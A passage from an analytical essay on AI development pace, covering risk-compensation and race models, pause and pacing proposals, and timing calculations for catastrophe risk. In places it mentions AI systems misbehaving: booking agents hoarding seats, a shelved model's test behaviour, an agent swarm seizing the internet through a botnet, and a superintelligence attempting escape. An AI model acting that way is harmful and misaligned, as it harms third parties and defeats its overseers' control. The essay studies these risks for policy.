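Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k is how much the laboratory prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the laboratory's best choice, C = S − k, or no AI if S is below k. The chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

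Suppose, again for illustration, that k is 1 and S is 2. The laboratory chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work doubles S to 4, each unit of capability becomes half as dangerous in the formula, and the chance of survival would rise to 78% if C stayed at 1. But the laboratory now chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47%. It accepts the extra danger because the life it already had is now only a quarter of what it stands to lose, down from half.

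The result depends on capability having no upper limit. If going beyond C = 2 is impossible or brings no further benefit, safety work raises the chance of survival only after C reaches 2. Doubling S from 2 to 4 moves C from 1 to 2 and leaves the chance of survival at 61%. Doubling S again to 8 leaves C at 2 and raises the chance of survival to 78%.

Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit the performance boundary. It concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can and can't use the extra safety margin to push it further. When companies are fairly careful, a small safety improvement may only encourage them to take more risk. The group ignores the possibility that safety research also moves the boundary outwards, as RLHF arguably did. It considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in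 practice, since this requires quite restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of the safety benefit is much more plausible.

### Whether developers are holding back

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, many later studies found little or no such effect, but NASCAR races provide especially strong evidence for it. This fits the models, because a racing driver who goes slightly faster has a much better chance of winning, while an ordinary driver saves only a few minutes. Drivers may also take years to notice that their cars are safer, so a study that ends too soon will miss their response.

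A commenter on the post doubted that risk compensation applies to AI yet. The commenter argued that it requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are giving up a lot of capability because of safety concerns. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety research can't make them go faster, and its benefits are straightforward. The post's author mostly agreed about the present but expected restraint to become more common as AI systems became more dangerous.

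That now seems to be happening. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests, and made ending its September pause conditional on additional safeguards. Under such a policy, success in safety research leads directly to more capability. The research can still be worthwhile, since OpenAI might otherwise have resumed with worse safeguards, but its benefit will be smaller than one would expect from comparing the same model with and without the safeguards.

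Not all safety work makes capability more attractive. A developer may decide to wait if a test reveals a hidden danger. The commenter thought much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which matters because the developer who most underestimates a danger is the one likely to press ahead. The post also recommends work that makes moderately capable systems safer, but not systems that developers are still afraid to release.

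### Safety research as a cause of deployment

Safety research can affect whether developers release a system, as well as how powerful it is. A cleaning robot that occasionally injured children would not sell, so its maker would have to keep it off the market until somebody fixed the fault. The developers of an advanced AI system don't want to die in a catastrophe, so they may wait until the risk seems acceptable to them. But they would receive much of the profit and bear only a small part of the harm, so they may accept far more risk than everyone else would.

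Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and safety research cuts this to 8%, which is low enough for its developer to release it. If nobody would have released the more dangerous version, the research has raised the risk from zero to 8%. If somebody would have released it anyway, the research has cut the risk from 20% to 8%. Let q be the chance that somebody would have released it anyway. Research then increases the expected risk if:

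8% > q × 20%, which means q < 40%

If a single developer has a 20% chance of going ahead without the safety research, the research does harm. With five such developers deciding independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead without it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the research does good. The numbers are invented and leave out the benefits of AI, but they show that competition has two opposite effects. It tempts each developer to trade safety gains for capability, but it also makes a lack of safety research less likely to keep a dangerous system off the market.

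A common reply to both arguments is that customers and developers want safe products anyway. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, one commenter points out that teams have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the advantages of reliable systems can change the outcome. In a real market, a company whose agent deletes its customers' files will soon lose those customers to a more careful rival, an effect missing from the Armstrong model, where precaution only slows a team down.

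This reply works well for failures that customers notice and suffer from, but it is weaker when the harm falls on other people, as it did when the booking agents hoarded seats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives such harms as a reason companies may invest too little in prevention. The reply also supports Nielsen's point that safety research makes AI easier to sell.

### Race models from 2026

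Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn published a working paper in 2026 about companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each company spends a larger share on speed as more companies enter the race. Companies may also keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

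In an invented example, two companies that are equally likely to win race for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 80 in a catastrophe. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = −15. If one drops out, the chance falls to 40%, and the company that dropped out can expect −0.4 × 80 = −32. Both would prefer that neither raced, since each would then get zero, but a company that drops out alone does worse than if it had kept racing. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some companies ask for regulation that would bind them all.

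The paper also finds that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down as well. Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little depends on rivals responding less than this. Limiting companies' resources does not always improve safety, because when there are only a few competitors, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that cheaper computing power raises or lowers safety depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with compute.

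*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually adjust how fast they develop capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle without risk, rises at a constant speed g, below 1. When the leading company is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time, and it may become more likely the further above the threshold the company is. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

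Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Two companies that are level at the threshold would both rather keep to it forever than race forever if:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit they give up by going at speed g instead of 1. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.05 a year, they prefer keeping to the threshold when the hazard exceeds 2.5% a year. Either company might still gain by breaking away, so this condition alone does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is a stable outcome when the hazard is low, and only lasting restraint is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and what each company expects of the other can decide which one happens.

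Safety research can therefore encourage either restraint or racing. If it makes the threshold rise faster, restraint becomes more attractive, because a company that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If it only lowers the hazard of exceeding the threshold, racing becomes more likely. Even when the threshold rises almost as fast as companies can advance, racing can remain stable if the hazard increases linearly with distance beyond the threshold.

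Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the 2013 model about secrecy. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut its precautions, whereas in the 2026 model it can slow down as long as it sees its rival doing the same. The later model seems closer to the present, when companies interact for years and often test AI systems internally for months before release. Its main weakness is that the threshold rises by itself, so companies can't affect it by doing more or less safety research.

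*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the motives for racing into impatience, the hazard companies share, and the contest for the prize. The distinction matters for policy because merging all the companies would end the contest but would not make anyone more patient.

### The case for racing and the case against it

Some people think that governments, especially the US government, should deliberately race to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view and argues against it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They fear what an authoritarian state would do with that power, and they think other countries are already racing or soon will be. In 2024, an official US commission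 on relations with China advised Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Supporters of faster AI development respond to safety concerns by arguing, as Anthropic does, that alignment research depends on advanced systems, so slowing AI down would slow that research too. They also argue that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and that a small lead could quickly become a large one if AI begins to speed up its own development.

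Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time for safety work at every level of capability. Suppose that without a race, researchers would have 12 months to study each new generation of models before the next one arrived. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have only six. They still study every generation, but they know less about each when the next one arrives. A race also gives companies a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capability.

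The argument about time is sound if the amount of safety work done each month stays the same or falls. Supporters of racing could answer that a race also brings in money, and that doing twice as much safety work each month would make up for having half as long. But more money can't speed up some work, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use. Laws and treaties also take time, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that several of the worst dangers, including preventive war and deliberate misuse, need that kind of response.

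They add that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. A test that shows that a model is dangerous achieves little if the developer must release it anyway to keep up in the race. Racing therefore reduces both the amount and the value of the safety research that supporters of racing rely on.

The dispute can be put as a game between two countries. These are the payoffs to one of them:

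| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2, or 1 after allowing for the added risks |

With the original payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would do better if they both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers they describe. Racing is still the better choice against a rival whose behaviour is fixed, since 1 is more than the 0 a country gets by holding back while its rival races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does.

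Let p be the chance that the rival holds back if one's own country does, and q the chance that it holds back if one's own country races. With the revised payoffs, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. Holding back is better if p − q is more than one third, so a country's restraint has to make its rival's restraint much more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so the exact threshold has little significance. If a race between both countries were worse than domination by the rival, the payoff for that race would be below zero, and holding back would be better even if the rival were certain to race.

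They also doubt that winning would be worth so much. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate, and a rival that is falling behind can copy the leader's models, steal them or sabotage its data centres. This makes the prize less certain, but also means a race could end in attacks on the leader. Their argument seems to me stronger against starting a race than against continuing one, because it is harder to win a rival's trust after years of trying to beat it.

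### How to tell whether developers behave this way

When people play a race as a game, they behave somewhat as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same game, gives the rules. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The leader at the end wins a prize, but each unsafe move raises the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned.

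In this game, an accident ruins only the company that caused it. The players therefore had more reason to be careful than companies whose accidents mostly hurt other people, and less reason to care about their opponent's accidents. The game also can't show how executives behave when they must answer to engineers, lawyers and customers.

Companies' own records would provide better evidence of risk compensation. Researchers could compare the risk a company estimated for each release before and after it adopted a better safety method. If the company fully compensated, estimated risk would stay about the same while capability rose faster than planned, whereas without compensation, risk would fall and the company's plans would stay the same. Published test results can't settle this. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and in some ways better behaved, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether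 the company would have released a weaker model if Astra had behaved worse.

The race models predict instead that a company will shorten its safety tests when a rival gets close. A rival's surprise release would be a good way to check this, because it wouldn't make the company's own model any safer. If the company then brought its launch forward and dropped planned tests, competition would be the likely reason. Voluntary pauses could show whether rivals slow down in response, as Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues predict, though researchers would need to know what the rivals had been planning. Embedded evaluators could collect much of this information if companies let them see internal schedules and risk estimates.

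Companies may also not weigh safety against performance as neatly as the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* uses a similar assumption about reasonable developers in a hurry, but says that a safety measure's political feasibility may not depend mainly on how much usefulness it sacrifices. If so, a company might reject a measure that sacrifices little usefulness, or accept one that sacrifices a lot, for reasons the models leave out.

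Even if complete records showed that a company deployed more capability after a safety advance, they would not show whether total risk rose. That also depends on how much danger the advance removed, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured this.

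## What a slower pace of capability research would buy

Slowing capability research would give safety researchers more time to study each generation of models. It would also prolong the period in which people live with systems nobody fully understands, and delay any benefits from better models. Supporters of pacing, a pause, a long halt or faster research weigh these effects very differently.

### Pacing without stopping

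Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons for it in September 2026. The first was that he thought AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

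According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the extra time from slower development for alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence". His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

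In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier companies. Three of them, on risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, would mainly reveal what companies are doing, though regulators could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two are meant to slow development directly. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the other would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on compute but proposes no values for them.

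The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time the waiting periods would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
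| 14 days, as in Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row is based on the generous assumptions that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide less than six months of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, so most of that time would have to come from the thresholds.

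### Pausing to seek an agreement

Lifland supports much of Amodei's proposed law but thinks Amodei is asking for too little time. His group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so it probably can't get those years without an international agreement.

The group therefore wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, while governments tried hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

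Under this plan, the United States would pause development and use the time its lead allows to negotiate an agreement. The group estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, so negotiators would have that long to settle the terms and a way of checking them. If they failed, the United States would resume with little lead left. The plan is much more attractive to someone who thinks that another year of full-speed development would probably end badly anyway.

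*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer halt. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of human extinction, large-scale misuse or conflict between states. Verification is central to the design because the parties don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

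Some American politicians want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. An American law alone would not solve the problem of foreign developers.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan are more cautious about slowing down. They worry that it would delay new medicines and cheap robotic labour. They want the government to prepare now so that it can slow AI later if necessary, choosing steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. This avoids an early commitment to a slowdown, but someone still has to recognise when one is needed, and Amodei thinks it is needed now.

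### Danger per month and danger per advance

A slower pace does not reduce every kind of danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a dangerous state from the risk of taking a dangerous step. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the second kind transition risk (Binder, 2021, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*).

For AI, state hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to escape control. Step hazard is the danger of each advance, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability moves, however long the move takes. If nobody learns anything along the way, the total is:

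Cumulative hazard = sum over all levels of (state hazard per month × months spent at that level) + sum of all step hazards

A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI passes through ten levels and spends two months at each. State hazard is 0.5% a month, and step hazard is 1% per advance. Each adds up to 10%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. At half the speed, state hazard doubles to 20% while step hazard stays at 10%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 26%. But if safety researchers use the extra months to halve both hazards at every level, the total hazard falls to 15% and the chance of catastrophe to 14%. In this example, they have to remove a third of the hazard before the slower pace lowers the chance of catastrophe.

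### The argument that speed is safer

One argument for going faster is based on state hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a world in which the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level, so a faster world is more likely to survive if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed.

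Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because it holds the annual risk at its current level. If that risk stays at 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Going backwards is no better, because a world returned to 1924 might be safer for a while but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

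Trammell and Aschenbrenner then account for policy. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and miss the money less, so they spend more on safety. Risk can therefore rise with technology at first and fall later. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed the same pattern. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

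The newsletter post *AI acceleration* presents the work as a reason to think that faster AI development may be safer, which goes well beyond the model. The model's main result is about speeding up all technology together, and it assumes that the world is already on course to become safe. A faster frontier AI industry would not bring vaccines, treaties and regulators forward at the same rate.

Speed does not help in the same way with step hazard, where each experiment carries its own risk, because doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. A passage from the newer version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth increases this risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Two advances in one year would then be more than twice as dangerous as one. That seems plausible for AI, because a company training two generations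 of models in quick succession has less time to learn from the first.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the size of the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1% and increase natural existential risk by only 0.0001%. It puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand per century, or roughly 0.001% a year. On those figures, avoiding other disasters is not a good reason to speed up AI. The figures are judgements, however, and leave out the state hazard of AI systems already in use, which a slower pace would prolong most directly.

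### Differential progress

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, rather than treat technology as one thing that goes faster or slower. He called this differential technological development, and people concerned with AI often use the broader term differential progress. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Getting a vaccine a year before an engineered virus is far better than getting it a year after, even if that means both arrive sooner.

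Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which an unbalanced acceleration is disastrous. They write the hazard at time t as the product of a dangerous technology, A, and an index of everything else that affects safety, x, which falls as protection improves:

Hazard = A × x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = 1 / (1 + t)²

When k is 0.5, cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k rises to 1.5, danger grows too fast for protection to offset it, so cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible. If k stays at 0.5 but protection improves faster, so that x is 1 / (1 + t)³, cumulative hazard falls to 2/3 and the chance of survival rises to about 51%.

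A slowdown is differential progress only if safety work continues while capability research slows, as it would if researchers moved from capability to safety. The two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. RLHF, for example, began as a safety project and became the basis of a product. An inspector can see that a company is using chips for training more easily than she can see whether the training is for safety. Differential progress can also come from speeding up safety research, and whether to put effort into that or into slowing capability depends on how much protection an extra month of safety research provides.

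### Gan's model of one laboratory

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model centred on that unknown in November 2026. The model covers a single laboratory's progress from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, is 0 at the start and 1 at the end.

The laboratory's compute, K, doubles every six months in the numerical example. It divides this compute among customers, capability research and safety research, in shares i, x and s that add up to 1. Three equations describe what follows:

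Growth of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Growth of safety knowledge = σ(F) × y(s)

Hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

In the first equation, φ(F) rises with capability because better models speed up research, and ε is 0.5, so four times the research compute gives twice the speed. In the second, σ(F) is the knowledge gained in a month when safety research has its usual share of compute, and y(s) is how much faster that research goes with a larger share. In the third, h is state hazard, k is step hazard and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard of the present model and every later one.

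Extra compute speeds up safety research less than proportionally. The laboratory normally gives safety research 5% of its compute. Raising that share to 100%, a 20-fold increase, would multiply the rate of learning in safety research by only 2.74.

A regulator wants to make two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, which in this example is 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, so it can last at most 30.

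Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. This one means that catastrophe would typically come within weeks.) Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times:

2^5.8 ≈ 57

If safety research is as productive as the example assumes and gets all the compute, one halving takes 2.9 months and all the required halvings take at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If its productivity is below about 57% of the assumed level, the work takes more than 30 months even with all the compute, and no policy can keep both promises.

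Gan finds a policy that comes close to this minimum. For a year, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research. Because its compute quadruples during that year, it can then follow its original capability path, exactly one year late, with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and the rest still goes to safety. The policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

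At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the example. The 75% figure is based on a different productivity, at which the same policy lowers the risk to 2%.

Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small because most of the value comes late, when compute is plentiful. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the assumed value could choose a gentler policy, with 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year services and about half of two-year services, and a risk of 8% would remain.

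These results rest on judgements, not measurements. Gan takes five inputs from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month period, the 75% risk, the permitted one-year delay, the number of companies, and a 40% risk under a system in which assessors cap each company's danger. To estimate the productivity of safety research, he treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive the research would have to be to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. By this calculation, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. No experiment supports this number, and the true productivity is unknown. Most of the remaining inputs, such as the returns to extra compute, are his own illustrative values.

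Other people's estimates would give different results. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. If the 18-month period lasted 36 months, the loss of five-year services would rise from 13% to 43%. If half of what researchers learned stopped working as models advanced, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than the example assumes.

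The ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policy's risk is much lower only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Limiting danger or limiting compute

Gan's model helps explain why Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how to slow down. Amodei's thresholds limit danger, but the delay could be any length because a company must wait until its safety work is good enough. Lifland favours caps on research compute, which set the length of the delay without limiting the danger. Regulators can count chips, but they can't yet measure danger well, and Lifland expects the judgement to be contested whenever a government tries to block a model.

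Gan compared several rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works:

| Rule | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Early pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Monthly ceiling on hazard | Between 24 points higher and 74 points lower |
| Only older models may do AI research | Between 12 points higher and 36 points lower |

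The first two rules move compute into safety research early. The other rules can cause most of their delay near the end, when every extra month with a powerful model is dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the rule about older models would raise it by 16.8.

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a mild version of that last rule. Gan's version lasts 21 months, so Gan's results don't show that the shorter wait would do harm. They do suggest that the benefit of waiting depends on how the company uses its compute in the meantime. Amodei would let the company use the new model for safety work.

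### Whether a pause leads to a jump

An overhang is unused potential that lets capability jump once somebody uses it. During a pause in training, factories keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, companies can use all of these at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. People would also have had less practice living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

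In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only 5.2 months if the laboratory then returns to its usual shares of compute. When it resumes, it has four times as much compute as when it stopped, so it does research twice as fast at the same level of capability.

Even if safety research achieves nothing during the early pause and the laboratory later catches up, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This is because the laboratory waits while its model is fairly harmless, then moves quickly through the levels where state hazard is high. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The calculation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider possible, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit.

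Regulators can also prevent much of the jump. Gan describes a year of safety research followed by a return to the old path, in which the laboratory is allowed to use only an eighth of its compute for capability, so it never catches up. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as training, which should limit how many unused algorithms build up. Chips are harder to limit, although companies would have less reason to buy them if they couldn't use them for training. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a short pause that ends suddenly, with no limits afterward.

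### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom's paper also makes a serious case against waiting too long. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately, instead of never, increases life expectancy if:

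(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

How long to wait for AI to become safer depends on whether the added safety outweighs the risk of dying before the launch. In a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, people have 40 years left on average, and so about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A year's delay therefore lowers their chance of living to see the launch by about 2.5%. Waiting is worthwhile if safety work that year raises the chance of success by a greater proportion.

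Suppose each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk is 50%, a year's work raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of one tenth, and waiting is clearly worth it. If the risk is 20%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, which only just makes up for the deaths that occur during the wait. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is about nine years. Bostrom's full model also usually gives delays of less than ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

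The old and the sick would gain more from speed than others because they have less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. Valuing distant years less usually lengthens that delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

Bostrom says he chose to count only existing people in this paper, and he cites his 2003 work, which found that very long delays can be right if future generations count. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he says he would not endorse this restricted view all things considered, though it may form part of a better one. A critic there predicted that people would quote the calculation in support of acceleration anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström did read it as support for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances in *Full speed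 ahead*.

The benefits of speed also look smaller when economists measure them in consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a number, θ, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good more consumption can do, so a planner in the model accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When θ is 1 or below, the planner accepts much more. This weakens any case for speed that rests on wealth. It applies only partly to Bostrom's argument, because the benefit he has in mind is longer life.

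### An early pause or a late one

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Safety researchers could then study the real system, and he expects their progress to be fastest just after it arrives. A pause long before then might achieve little and leave people unwilling to try again.

Gan's model usually favours an earlier pause. It values a short pause by comparing what researchers learn with the danger of standing still:

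Value of a month's pause = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − current state hazard

At the start of the example, ordinary safety research gives 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. Near the end, little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce and the existing model is already dangerous, so after month 16.7 of 18, even a pause that moves research compute to safety does more harm than good.

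The best date changes if later models make safety research much more productive. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then reduces the risk of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so a badly chosen date would matter little in this case.

The two recommendations are less opposed than they look. Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can already do all software engineering, which may be late on Bostrom's timeline. Bostrom's pause also comes before wide deployment, so the state hazard during it could be low. That depends on whether the developer can secure a finished superintelligence against theft and the system's own attempts to escape for the months it takes to study it. If the developer can't, an earlier pause is much safer.

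### Rivals and unwilling governments

All these calculations treat the pace as something people can choose. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *AI acceleration* describes how Aschenbrenner similarly fears that China will get superintelligence first. It connects this fear to Toby Ord's "world in chains", a worldwide totalitarian government that nobody could overthrow. Someone who considers such a government nearly as bad as extinction has a reason to accept some risk of extinction to prevent it.

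Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's side called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto concludes that a slowdown won't happen.

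Amodei's conditions make Chinese suspicion easy to understand. The Indian Express reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. These measures would protect the lead that would let American companies slow down safely. But China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, and its government is unlikely to join an agreement on those terms unless it fears the technology more than it fears the United States.

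In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but as systems approach superintelligence, people will be able to look at what existing systems already do. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

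Ord's argument depends on gradual progress. If capability jumps after a long pause, or if AI begins to speed up AI research, governments may get little warning before the systems they would need to agree on are built. A slower pace would give them more time to see the danger for themselves, even if safety researchers learned less from the delay than they hoped.

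## Using AI systems to do the safety research

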